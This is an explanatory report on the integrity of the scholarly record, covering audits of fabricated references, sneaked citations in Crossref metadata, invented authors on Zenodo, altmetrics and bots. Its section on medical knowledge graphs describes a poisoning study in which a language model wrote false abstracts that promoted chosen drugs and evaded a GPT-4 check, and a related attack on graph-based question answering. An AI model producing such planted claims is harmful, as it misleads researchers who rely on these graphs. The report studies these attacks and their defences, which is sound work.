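### The Lancet audit and the conference counts

The Lancet team screened nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers containing more than 125 million references. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese press interview with the lead researcher, Maxim Topaz, reports about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) instead reports the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The last figure is about 36.1 papers per 10,000, so affected papers had an average of about 1.6 fabricated references each (56.9 ÷ 36.1).

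To compare this audit with the one that covered four archives, we need a rate per reference. The papers averaged about 50 references each, so 56.9 per 10,000 papers is about 1.1 per 10,000 references, or 0.011%. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, about 24 times as high, although it covers an earlier month.

Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet team could check only some references. According to Practical Neurology, their audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so the team could catch an invented reference only if it had another paper's identifier. The team also checked how many of its flags were correct, but not how many fabricated references it missed. The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum. It is still good evidence of a rapid increase, as long as the share of fabrications with a false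 identifier did not change much.

According to the interview with Topaz, the rate was also about 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, and their authors often use AI to summarise the literature. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Retraction Watch reports that two former medical editors, Bauchner and Rivara, favour retracting any paper that contains an invented reference, while Topaz would retract only if the reference is central to the paper's conclusions. Under Clarivate's rule, retraction would exclude all of a paper's citations from impact factors, including those to real work.

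Researchers have also checked computing conferences by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences and confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). In computing education, Denny and colleagues found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where they affected 2.3% of papers. These counts are smaller than the statistical estimates, but they are based only on references that someone searched for and could not find.

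### A fabrication rate that fell from 17% to 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of language-model research could not be traced. A reader then asked how this figure was consistent with the paper's breakdown of the failures. İlter re-examined the work, withdrew the result and published a new audit of the same 50 papers in November.

The original program extracted citations from PDFs, which describe where characters go on a page and often lose the spaces between words. So it joined many identifiers to the web address that followed them, looked up the combined string, and recorded a hallucinated citation when it found no match. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

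For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files, where each entry is separate and complete. This produced 9,281 references, up from 5,514. The new program also recorded failed lookups separately from completed searches that found nothing. İlter reviewed the 326 doubtful cases with help from an AI assistant and concluded that 13 of the 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated.

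The original program flagged 939 citations as phantoms, but none of them was fabricated. Most were real works, and 208 did not correspond to any reference. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the program had extracted nothing.

The new figure comes from a sample covering one narrow subject, and no second person checked İlter's verdicts. The 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% treats the references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would have been about 0.02%, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. This added uncertainty does not support the original 17.0%, which came from faults in the program.

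Other audits that use PDFs, such as the one by Sakai and colleagues, face the same danger. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, of which only 295 contained a confirmed fabrication. Because they checked by hand, the false alarms took time to check but did not inflate their result. Structured data can be wrong too. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 suspicious references, the most common explanation was that the entry was correct in the PDF but garbled in the publisher's metadata.

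### Whether a baseline solves the problem

Comparing results with a baseline removes any error that stays constant. If İlter had run the original program on surveys from 2021, it would probably have flagged a similar share of their references, and the excess would have been close to zero. Zhao and colleagues used a baseline, so they are much less exposed to this mistake, even though they read about 39% of arXiv papers from PDFs.

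But subtracting a baseline does not remove an error that grows over time. In the earlier example, 120 of every 10,000 references were unmatched before 2023 and 159 in August 2025. If ordinary failures had risen from 120 to 140, only 19 of the 159 would be fabricated, and the true rate would be 0.19% instead of 0.39%. Ordinary failures could rise if authors cite more very recent papers, which indexes have not yet added, or more blog posts and technical reports. Of the 326 doubtful references İlter reviewed, 79 were to material of this kind.

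The conference data allow a rough test of the method. In 2024, 0.44% of the references that Sakai and colleagues extracted had no match. At that rate, about 1,960 of the 445,933 references from 2025 would have been unmatched. The actual number was 2,804, about 840 more. The 275 papers from 2025 with confirmed fabrications contained at most about 800 unmatched references. The team stopped checking each paper after confirming one fabrication, so it could have confirmed between 275 and 800. As an estimate of fabricated references, the excess was therefore slightly too high at best and about three times too high at worst, unless the hand checks missed many fabrications. They may have missed some, because the team gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

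Other evidence suggests that the rise in the four archives is mostly real. The rise appeared in all four, although their reference lists came from different kinds of files. Papers with stronger signs of machine-written text also had more unmatched references, and hand-checked counts rose over the same period. The estimate of 146,932 could be a few times too high if ordinary failures have grown, or too low if the title search accepted many chimeric references. It is good evidence that there are at least tens of thousands of references to nonexistent papers a year, but not that there are close to 147,000.

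### Thinly spread or concentrated

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. İlter reaches the opposite conclusion from 50 papers, of which two contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references and 46 contained none.

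These findings conflict less than they seem to. The two worst papers İlter examined had 7 fabricated references out of 336 and 4 out of 194, about 2% each. Both would fall in Zhao and colleagues' lightly affected group. Most papers have no fabricated references, and most affected papers have only a few among many real ones. About two-thirds of the affected conference papers likewise have only one or two unmatched references.

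Fabricated references usually appear to be spread thinly across papers, but some are clustered. Topaz describes a 2025 surgery paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and a group of 11 papers in one journal that shared two authors and contained 15 fabricated references between them. Fabricated references may also be somewhat less thinly spread than they appear, because random matching errors tend to scatter single unmatched references across many papers. A journal that rejected only papers with obviously false bibliographies would miss most of the affected papers.

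### Who gets the credit

A fabricated reference often adds nothing to anyone's h-index, because databases normally have no record of the invented work to link it to. The real paper that should have been cited receives one citation fewer, but no database records the omission.

A chimeric reference can add to a real paper's count. Denny and colleagues found a reference that had the correct title, conference and DOI of a real paper on AI-generated code but named three prominent scholars who had not written it. A database that matches by DOI would credit the paper's actual authors, while a reader of the bibliography would credit the wrong people. Nature (2026) describes a different mixture, noticed by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The citation's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature* and gave a DOI that did not lead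 to the preprint.

Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in these references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher, so many are invented. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. One would expect this from a model whose training data contains some names far more often than others.

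Invented papers probably have a tiny effect on these prominent researchers' indicators. An invented paper with three citations would not raise an h-index of 60, even if Google Scholar added it to the researcher's profile. The same paper would raise the h-index of a junior researcher with two papers, each cited three times, from 2 to 3.

In papers with invented references, the real references may matter more, because databases count them normally. If an author accepts 20 suggestions from a chatbot and one is invented, the other 19 still count as citations. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers also favoured prominent researchers, more than references did in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists. They see this as a sign that language models are directing more citations to people who already have many. However, affected papers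 also tend to come from people who have published less, and newcomers may cite famous researchers more often even without a chatbot. The comparison does not rule out this explanation, so it supports their interpretation but does not prove it.

### Phantom entries in Google Scholar

Google Scholar can create an entry for a work that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for old books and reports that are not online, but the Abu Dhabi experiment showed that made-up works can get entries in the same way.

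A Google Scholar entry can make an invented paper look real. An author publishes a fabricated reference, and Google Scholar adds an entry for it with one citation. A second author, checking the same title or looking for work on the subject, finds the entry, imports it into their reference software and cites it. Once the second paper is online, the entry has two citations and looks more convincing to a third author.

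Sakai and colleagues found one such case. Google Scholar lists a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" as part of a 2024 conference, but the conference published no such paper and the team could find nothing similar elsewhere. At least two papers have cited it. The team also found a real paper whose entry had the wrong arXiv number, and the mistake had spread to hundreds of later citations. They therefore warn that a fabricated reference does not prove that the citing author used a language model, because the author may have trusted a database that already contained the error.

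Zhao and colleagues found that references to phantom entries had increased steeply since 2024 in all four archives. They did not trace how each entry spread, so they can't say how often authors copied a reference from Google Scholar and how often several models invented the same one. The test of 26 models suggests that copying is the more likely explanation when several papers cite the same phantom. Topaz and colleagues included 50 published passages that had contained a fabricated reference, and the models rarely produced anything close to the original fabrication, usually inventing a different paper instead. Models that search the web or learn from these papers in training might behave differently.

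Phantom entries also make later audits less reliable. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. Their audit would therefore count every reference to an invented paper as real if enough papers had cited it.

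## False records in scholarly knowledge graphs

Fabricated references rarely add to citation counts, but false links between real papers do, as do links from invented papers to real ones. These errors enter scholarly knowledge graphs, which store records as nodes and the relations between them as edges.

In a graph of publications, such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar or Dimensions, the nodes are papers, authors, journals and institutions, and the edges are relations such as "wrote", "published in" and "cites". Citation counts come from these graphs. In a graph of claims, the nodes are the things that papers discuss, such as drugs, genes and diseases, and the edges are statements that software extracts from the papers' text, such as "this drug treats this disease". Medical researchers use graphs of claims to look for new uses for existing drugs.

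These graphs are too large to check by hand. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) uses an open citation graph with 1.96 billion links, which would take one person 62 years to check at one link per second without a break.

### How one error spreads

A small publication graph might have five nodes: a researcher, the researcher's papers P and Q, and papers X and Y by other people. X cites both P and Q, and Y cites only P. The researcher has three citations and an h-index of 1, because only P has two citations.

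A graph of claims can be just as small, with drugs A and B, genes 1 and 2, and one disease. Genuine papers report that both drugs act on gene 1, that drug B also acts on gene 2, and that gene 1 contributes to the disease. A program that ranks the drugs by how many genes connect each to the disease finds a tie, because both connect only through gene 1.

| Error | What enters the graph | Result before | Result after |
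|---|---|---|---|
| False edge | "Y cites Q" | 3 citations, h-index 1 | 4 citations, h-index 2 |
| False node | An invented paper that cites P and Q | 3 citations, h-index 1 | 5 citations, h-index 2 |
| False claim | "Gene 2 contributes to the disease" | Drugs A and B tie | Drug B ranks first |

The false edge also adds one to the citation counts of the journal that published Q and of the researcher's university. The false claim changes the ranking of two drugs it does not mention, so someone who looked up the evidence on drug B would find only genuine papers.

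### Seven references in print and 47 at Crossref

In 2022, a Hindawi article had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Screening software had already flagged it for tortured phrases. According to Retraction Watch's *how thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023), Guillaume Cabanac noticed the mismatch and found only one citation in Google Scholar, which usually shows more than other services. Google Scholar takes citations from the papers themselves. The 107 citations came from Crossref metadata, and the papers that supposedly cited the article did not mention it.

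Besançon and colleagues traced most of these sneaked references to three journals from one Indian publisher. They collected each article's reference list from the publisher's website, Crossref and Dimensions. One article had seven references in print. Its Crossref record had 47, the seven genuine references plus 40 sneaked ones. Dimensions listed 13 references for the article, none of them genuine, so the seven works it actually cited got no credit there.

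References are hard to match one by one because each service formats them differently, so the team compared the lengths of the lists:

registered references − printed references = sneaked references − lost references

A lost reference is one that appears in the paper but is missing from the database. Dimensions listed 13 references for this article, six more than the seven in print. But all 13 were sneaked references and all seven printed ones were lost, so the difference understated the number of sneaked references by seven. An article with five sneaked references and five lost ones would show no difference. The difference is therefore only a lower bound on the number of sneaked references, provided that the count of printed references is right.

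Crossref listed more references than the publisher's website for 230 of the 3,506 articles. The 5,978 extra references made up 9.1% of all those registered for the three journals. They mainly benefited a few journals and two researchers, who gained 3,103 and 1,564 citations. Two of the journals that benefited were hijacked titles, which are fakes that imitate a genuine journal.

Carelessness probably caused some of the surplus. One article's list of 150 references appeared twice in its Crossref record, and another's list of 27 appeared four times. These repeats account for 231 of the 5,978 surplus entries. The total is therefore a minimum for surplus entries, but the number of fraudulent ones could be lower. Duplicates like these did not inflate citation counts at Dimensions, which listed each reference at most once.

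### A journal with 80,205 sneaked references

In July 2024, a reader alerted Besançon and colleagues to a three-month-old article in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* that had 237 citations. In their second study, the team examined 4,077 records from this journal and found 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 of them. The affected records averaged about 29 each, and some had as many as 71. All the sneaked references cited the same journal.

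One article gained 6,059 of these references, more than twice the number of affected records (2,782), so many records must have listed it several times. OpenAlex showed about 1,800 citations for the article and Dimensions about 1,700. A database that counts each citing paper only once could show at most 2,782 citations from this source, which would explain much of the difference.

Almost all the articles that gained citations were registered in 2024, the same year as the articles citing them. If the cited articles were also published that year, the citations came too early to raise the journal's impact factor, but they could immediately raise citation totals and authors' h-indices. Besançon and colleagues saw no reason to think the authors were responsible.

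The team counted 80,205 sneaked references by finding the last printed reference in the registered list and counting the entries after it. This worked because the sneaked references were all at the end. A full-text comparison works wherever they are in the list. For each registered reference, a program searches the paper's full text for the most similar passage and scores the similarity from 0 to 100. If the best score is below 60, it counts the reference as sneaked.

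If a Crossref record has 30 references and the program finds close matches for 22 of them in the paper, it counts the other eight as sneaked, even if the paper also contains eight references that never reached Crossref. In that case both lists have 30 references, so comparing their lengths would show no difference.

The full-text comparison found 80,909 sneaked references, within 1% of the other figure. This method can fail if a page header interrupts a reference in the PDF, and it does not work if the publisher deposited DOIs without the text of the references. The agreement is good evidence for the total in this journal, though both methods used the same PDFs and Crossref records.

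### What a scan of 47 million documents could show

Besançon and colleagues also tried to search the whole literature, using a database of 47,170,721 documents published since 2000. Software had already extracted the documents' reference lists from the PDFs. The researchers flagged every document whose extracted list was less than 95% as long as its list at Crossref.

The scan flagged 4,172,499 documents, or about one in 11. But the extraction software sometimes misses references in the printed list, which makes the registered list look padded. In the journal with 80,205 sneaked references, a length comparison using this software overstated the total by 7%, and for one article it was off by 465 references. If the software missed more than 5% of the references in one document in 11, that error alone could account for every flagged document.

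The team tried to identify the surplus references by matching the two lists, but many printed references had no DOI, and some genuine references were in supplementary files that the software had not read. About 1.56 million documents had between 5 and 500 more references at Crossref than in the extracted list. Times Higher Education's *Open-access journal sanctioned over metadata ‘manipulations’* (2025) overstates this result when it says that more than a million papers have at least five more references in their metadata than in their official bibliographies, because the scan compared the metadata with the software's version of those bibliographies. We cannot tell from the scan whether sneaked references are common or rare.

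Surplus references, even when confirmed, may be accidental. A dentistry journal that has since closed seems to have sent Crossref the same list of 155 references for every article, replacing only the first entries with the article's own. The record for an article with 20 references would therefore include 135 left over from the old list. One researcher gained many citations this way, but Besançon and colleagues concluded that an honest error was the most likely cause.

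### Lost references

In the three Indian journals, lost references were far more common than sneaked ones. At least 24,712 of the 60,635 printed references, or 40.7%, were missing from Dimensions. The abstract of the first study, and the news report based on it, give the missing share as 56%. That figure is the result of dividing 36,939, the number of references that Dimensions did list, by 65,836.

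Crossref's records lacked only about 777 of the printed references, so most of the losses happened later, when Dimensions tried to match references to its own records. These losses can be explained without fraud. Besançon and colleagues blame incomplete or incorrect metadata for many of them, and Dimensions had no record for some works, such as a technical report from a British university.

Dimensions listed at least 1,016 surplus references for the same journals, so the known losses were about 24 times as large as the known gains. Both counts are minimums, and the journals are too unusual to represent the literature. Lost references take a citation or two from each of thousands of authors, who may never notice, while sneaked references can give one person thousands of citations.

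### What Crossref did

Crossref investigated the first case and confirmed the findings, and the publisher removed the sneaked references from its records when asked. In the second case, Crossref contacted the publisher in November 2024 and concluded from its replies that the publisher had intended to manipulate the citation record. Crossref's *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature* reports that Crossref suspended the publisher's ability to register new records and has seen no evidence of a large-scale problem, but the only large-scale search could not have provided such evidence.

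The journal blamed a clerical error and told Times Higher Education that it had fired the supervisor of the employee responsible. Error explained the padded list at the dentistry journal, but it is less convincing here because the number of sneaked references per article rose gradually over eight months and they all benefited the same journal. But most of the articles that benefited gained only one citation, which is an odd result for a deliberate scheme. Besançon and colleagues found it hard to distinguish manipulation from malfunction using the data alone, so the case for intent depends largely on correspondence that Crossref has not published.

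Crossref started the process of revoking the publisher's membership, but the outcome is unclear. The journal's name is not on Crossref's list of revoked members, which has entries up to February 2025, but the list names organisations, so the publisher could appear under another name. The list, which leaves out members removed over unpaid bills or sanctions, has only 17 entries since 2019. Nine are for the publisher OMICS and organisations connected to it. Crossref has more than 24,000 members, according to its *Member Practices* (2025), and over 200 more join each month.

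The number is small partly because of the procedure. Crossref first asks a member to correct the problem, then suspends its access, and revokes membership only if the problem continues. A board committee must approve the decision, and the member can appeal. These steps protect honest publishers that make mistakes. But expelling a publisher doesn't correct its old records. Someone must still remove the 80,000 references, and every database that copied them must update its copy.

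### Invented authors

False nodes can also enter a graph through other registration agencies. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) began by asking language models to make up experts, using 30 prompts for each type of request. When asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93%. Some names tended to appear together, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Later Claude models used these names less often.

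Brzozowski and Chung then searched academic databases for the names. Real people have these names too, so the two researchers checked whether anyone of that name worked in the stated field at the stated institution. They found papers by invented authors on ResearchGate, and Semantic Scholar had an author record for Elara Voss, a name that GPT models often generate. This record listed two papers, one with a genuine DOI and the other with a false affiliation to a Max Planck institute.

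The largest group was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Maiberg explains in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) that anyone with a free account there can create a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles from their earlier results and found 1,655 records for papers in journals that Crossref had no record of. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Uploaders can enter any publication date, but the registration agency's computer sets the registration date, so the mismatch is strong evidence of backdating.

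The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although the search included no author names. This suggests that a language model supplied at least some of the names. However, those papers make up less than 5% of the records, and none of the other frequent authors had a name that the tested models favoured. Brzozowski and Chung describe all 1,655 records as the work of invented authors, but their evidence is much stronger for the false journals and dates. Both journals have working websites, and some of the listed authors could be real people who submitted papers to them.

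In May 2026, Semantic Scholar contained none of the 1,655 records, so the damage is still mostly potential. Zenodo registers its DOIs with DataCite, an agency similar to Crossref, and any database that collects DataCite's metadata could import the records. OpenAlex recently added DataCite to its sources, according to *OpenAlex* (2025). The false papers cite real papers, but no real papers have cited them. If each false paper cited 20 real ones, a database that included them all would add 33,100 citations to the real papers' counts.

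A recurring name is a useful clue for now. The lead author told Maiberg that such names may soon stop revealing which model wrote a text, because new models train on web pages that already contain them. A name alone is never enough evidence, since a real Marcus Chen should not lose credit for having a common name. Crossref's draft rules would require members to ensure that their authors and editors are real people who made a genuine contribution, and to investigate reports to the contrary.

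### Merged authors, split authors and cloned journals

Author records can also be wrong when every author is real. Software has to determine whether papers under the same name are by one person. It can mistakenly combine two people's papers into a merged record or divide one person's papers between split records.

Wrongly merging or splitting author records can distort an h-index even when every paper and citation is genuine. Suppose one record has five papers with 9, 7, 6, 3 and 2 citations, and another has five with 8, 6, 5, 2 and 1. Each record has an h-index of 3, but the ten papers together have an h-index of 5. If the records belong to two people, merging them raises each person's apparent h-index from 3 to 5. If they belong to one person, keeping them separate lowers that person's apparent h-index from 5 to 3.

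Invented authors make this problem worse, because a false paper by "Marcus Chen" may end up on a real Marcus Chen's record. Crossref encourages publishers to include ORCID iDs, which distinguish researchers with the same name. These iDs help prevent accidental mix-ups, but only on papers that include them.

A cloned journal copies a real journal's title and appearance so that authors will send it papers and fees. Retraction Watch (2024) reports that Springer Global Publications used its Crossref membership to register DOIs for papers in 13 journals with names similar to those of established journals. The DOIs led to web pages that imitated the originals. The company said it did not publish any journals or create, review or manage the content. Because members may register only content they are responsible for, Crossref suspended the company for misrepresenting itself on its application. It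 revoked the company's membership in February 2025.

Similar titles alone do not prove cloning, because many legitimate journals have nearly identical names. Under Crossref's draft rules, journals are distinct if each has its own title and ISSN (the standard serial number for periodicals) in the ISSN register. A similar title is a problem under these rules when the journal also copies the original's design or uses a similar web address.

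If a fake journal uses a real journal's ISSN, a knowledge graph can confuse the two. The website of one of the two journals in the Zenodo records uses the ISSN of a genuine Chinese materials journal that Scopus has indexed since 1993. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* merges journal records that share an ISSN, a sensible way to handle title changes. But if a graph built this way included false papers with the Chinese journal's ISSN, it would count them as that journal's papers. If few people cited them, the journal's impact per paper would fall.

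### False claims in a medical graph

The best-known test of false claims is *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024). They built a graph from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers, with 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes as nodes. Software found the names in each sentence and used the grammar to infer how they were related. If papers disagreed about a relation, the graph kept the majority version. Other programs then used the whole pattern of links to rank the drugs by their relevance to a disease.

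The team first added a single false link between a drug and a disease, without writing any text. This raised the share of tested drugs in the top ten for the chosen disease from 1.9% to 64.3%. They then had a language model write a false abstract and mixed it with millions of real ones. One abstract was enough to move 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

One false abstract among 3.8 million can matter because the graph has about 88.6 million possible pairs of a drug and a disease. Even if every abstract linked a different pair, about 96% of the pairs would have no direct evidence. For most pairs, a false abstract would therefore be the only paper linking the drug and the disease, so the majority rule does not help. Raising a drug's rank for all diseases at once was much harder because it involves many more links.

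Yang and colleagues tested several defences:

- **Filtering suspicious links.** A strict filter greatly reduced the effect, but it also removed many genuine links and made the graph less useful. More lenient settings still let the false abstracts raise the drugs' ranks substantially.
- **Asking a language model to judge the abstracts.** Even at a strict setting, 78.2% of the false abstracts passed a check based on GPT-4. Human readers also had trouble telling them from genuine ones.
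- **Using better sources.** A graph built from peer-reviewed papers resisted better than one of the same size built from preprints.
- **Building a larger and more varied graph.** This helped too, but false abstracts still had a strong effect on the most complex graph when the filter was lenient.

Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than established ones, probably because the graph contains fewer genuine links about them. This weakness is serious because researchers gain most from a graph when they know little about a drug.

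The experiment shows that a ranking can be fragile, but not that anyone has manipulated one in practice. The false abstracts were never published, and the team did not test whether researchers would act on the results. A highly ranked drug becomes a candidate for further study and would normally go through laboratory tests and trials before any patient took it for the new purpose. Wasted research is therefore more likely than harm to patients, and it is a realistic concern because drug companies already use such graphs, as Yang and colleagues point out.

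Paper mills could cause similar damage unintentionally. A mill article that falsely links a gene to a cancer adds the same kind of edge to the graph as a genuine article does. But the study tested claims chosen to promote a particular drug, so its 71.3% figure is weak evidence of the effect of ordinary mill papers. A mill's false claims may also concern popular genes that have many genuine links.

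Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but a related experiment reached a similar result. *KEPo* (2026) tested systems in which a language model answers questions using a graph built from documents. False texts often misled these systems on medical material. The texts were less effective when the search drew on the whole graph than when it looked near a particular node, which fits the finding that single claims have mainly local effects. The two experiments involve different tasks, so *KEPo* supports the general conclusion but not the exact numbers.

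Some researchers propose checking a language model's answers against a knowledge graph. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) objects that the graphs are themselves built from the literature. If a model and a graph both contained a false claim from the same article, their agreement would not be evidence that the claim is true.

### Whether many sources make a graph safer

Large graphs are often defended on the grounds that they combine many sources. An error in one source should stand out against the others if the sources are independent. If each of three independent databases has a 5% chance of containing a particular false record, the chance that all three contain it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If all three copy their records from the same place, the chance is still one in 20, and checking more copies would not reduce it.

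OpenAlex and Dimensions had closely matching citation counts for the article with 6,059 sneaked references. Such a match would normally be reassuring, but both databases use reference lists from Crossref, so they had repeated the same false information. As Cabanac told Times Higher Education, when a publisher deposits unreliable data, "the manipulation spreads to multiple places". Google Scholar's count exposed the Hindawi article because it was based on the papers themselves instead of their Crossref records.

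Databases that share a source can still disagree. For the article with seven references in print, Crossref listed 47 and Dimensions listed 13, because Dimensions processes Crossref's data in its own way. All 13 were false, and all 13 were also on Crossref's list. A reader who took the different counts as a sign that the databases were independent might wrongly trust the references they shared.

Google Scholar also has phantom entries, so checking records against it will not reliably catch every error. If a citation mill puts 40 irrelevant references in an article, Google Scholar, Crossref and Dimensions may all record them correctly. Checking more databases would not expose the manipulation, because the records are accurate and the problem is why the references were added.

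Graphs of claims have the same weakness. Some of the suspect papers that Haider and colleagues found had copies at other web addresses, and a graph that treated the copies as separate papers could count one claim several times. A systematic review that relies on a mill article may also repeat its false result, so that two papers seem to support a claim based on at most one experiment. The larger graphs in Yang and colleagues' study did resist better, which partly supports the argument for size, but this was presumably because they contained more genuine evidence, which copies of the same paper would not add.

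A more useful test of a record is how many separate observations support it. The text of the citing paper is better evidence for a citation than a second database that copied the metadata. The time set by the registration agency's computer is better evidence for a publication date than another field the uploader filled in. For a medical claim, the number of separate experiments matters. A graph could show which observations are separate if it stored the origin of each link, but a user who sees only the final count or ranking cannot tell three observations from three copies of one.

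## Altmetrics: what online attention counts measure

Altmetrics draw on sources other than reference lists, so they could in principle expose errors that citation databases copy from one another. The two main providers are Altmetric, owned by Digital Science, and PlumX, owned by Elsevier. According to *Research Metrics in Altmetric*, a university guide from IUPUI, Altmetric's database contained more than 300 million mentions of more than 50 million research outputs in April 2026. Altmetric can count a mention only if the output has an identifier, such as a DOI, and the mention appears in a source the company tracks.

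### Attention, use and endorsement

| What people do | Examples | What it suggests | Counts toward the Altmetric Attention Score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, blogs, posts on X or Bluesky | Somebody mentioned the paper | Yes |
| Use | Downloads, saves in reference software | Somebody opened or kept the paper | No |
| Endorsement | Expert recommendations, citations in policy documents | Somebody recommended the paper or relied on it | Yes |

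The boundaries are not strict, since a policy document can cite a paper to reject it. *Impact of a Fulbright award* explains that PlumX sorts its counts into citations, usage, captures (such as saves), mentions and social media.

One reason to use altmetrics alongside citations is that they are faster. *On the Alignment of Post-Publication Reviews & Bibliometric and Altmetric Impact* (2025) points out that a citation appears only after somebody has written another paper and taken it through peer review. A post can appear on the day of publication. Altmetrics can also count attention from readers who do not publish. A nurse who changes a routine after reading a clinical trial will probably never cite it, but may save it or share it with colleagues online.

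### How the Altmetric Attention Score is calculated

The Altmetric Attention Score is a weighted count of an article's mentions. Many publishers display the score in a coloured ring beside the article. *The 20 most influential papers produced in the past decade* lists the default weights: 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for a citation in a policy document, patent or Wikipedia article, and 0.25 for a post on X, Facebook or Reddit.

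Altmetric explained in 2017 that the weights reflect how many people each type of source is likely to reach. Some rules also limit manipulation. Wikipedia adds 3 points however many of its articles cite the paper, and policy documents count once per issuing body. A hypothetical paper might score as follows:

| Mentions | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in two news outlets | 8 each | 16 |
| One blog post | 5 each | 5 |
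| Two documents from one government body | 3 per body | 3 |
| Three Wikipedia articles | 3 in total | 3 |
| 40 posts on X | 0.25 each | 10 |
| 100 saves in Mendeley, a reference manager | Not counted | 0 |
| **Total** | | **37** |

Two news stories add more to the Altmetric score than 40 posts do. The 100 saves may be the best sign that researchers intended to use the paper, but they don't raise the score because Altmetric counts only mentions whose source it can show to users.

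Real scores are harder to reproduce. The publishing consultant Davis (2021), in *Unpacking The Altmetric Black Box*, describes an article with one blog post and 25 tweets. The published weights give it a score of 5 + 25 × 0.25 = 11.25, but Altmetric gave it 25. Altmetric replied that it had not changed its method. Christian, in *A ‘no update’ update*, says that a tweet can be worth anything from 0.25 to just over 1, depending partly on how often the account has posted links to the same site.

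The tweets would have needed an average weight of (25 − 5) ÷ 25 = 0.8 to produce a score of 25. That is within Altmetric's range but far above 0.25, which Christian describes as the most common value. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the difference between two scores comes from these adjustments. Altmetric says the score does not measure quality and advises users to read the mentions.

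### Accounts that post papers automatically

Haustein, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Tweets as impact indicators*, reported that automated accounts produced a considerable number of tweets about arXiv papers. They warned against using raw tweet counts to evaluate research.

Arroyo-Machado, Herrera-Viedma and Torres-Salinas (2023), in *The Botization of Science?*, measured bot activity in 51 million Twitter mentions of 3.7 million papers. They used software that rates how automated an account looks from 0 to 1, and counted an account as a bot if it scored above 0.6 and had mentioned papers more than eight times. Only 0.23% of accounts met both conditions, but they wrote 11.53% of the tweets that were not retweets.

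The share varied by field. Bots wrote 39.4% of original tweets about papers in the broad mathematics category, compared with about 3% in the social sciences and in the arts and humanities. In a narrower mathematics category, 65% of the papers with any tweets were tweeted only by bots. A mathematics paper with five tweets may therefore have received no human attention.

Many of the busiest accounts were harmless feeds that alert followers to new papers. One feed for behavioural ecology made 43,538 mentions. A feed that selects papers by journal or keyword will post paper-mill articles along with genuine ones, so its posts do not show whether anyone found a paper useful.

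The study looked only for openly automated accounts, not bots that imitate people, so it probably underestimates automated posting. It also collected its tweets in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release and before Twitter (now X) stopped letting people develop bots for free. That restriction may have closed many harmless feeds, while language models can make bots harder to recognise from their posts by writing a different, plausible comment about every paper. The 2022 figures cannot be used to tell which change has had more effect.

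### From X to Bluesky

Social media counts also depend on where researchers post. After many of them left X, Altmetric added Bluesky in December 2024, according to Imperial College London's *Are Imperial publications gaining attention on Bluesky?* Altmetric added podcasts in October 2025 (Ellis, 2025, *Podcasts now count towards research impact in world first for Altmetric*).

*Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025) compared mentions of papers from seven journals on X and Bluesky. For *Nature*, 99% of papers had at least one mention on X and 92% had at least one on Bluesky. Papers in *Quantitative Science Studies* were mentioned by an average of 26.93 accounts on X. On Bluesky, the average was 0.60 in one data source and 12.44 in the other.

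That is a twentyfold difference for the same journal on the same network. A journal's count may drop because its readers have moved to another network, because they have lost interest, or because the provider has missed their posts. Comparing the counts of a 2021 paper and a 2025 paper is therefore risky, even if neither count includes fake attention.

### Attention to papers later retracted

In *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2021) matched each of 3,851 retracted papers with up to five others from the same journal, with similar dates, numbers of authors and author citation records. In the six months after publication, the retracted papers had more mentions on average than the matched papers on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference sources such as Wikipedia. The difference on Twitter remained after they removed tweets that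 criticised the papers.

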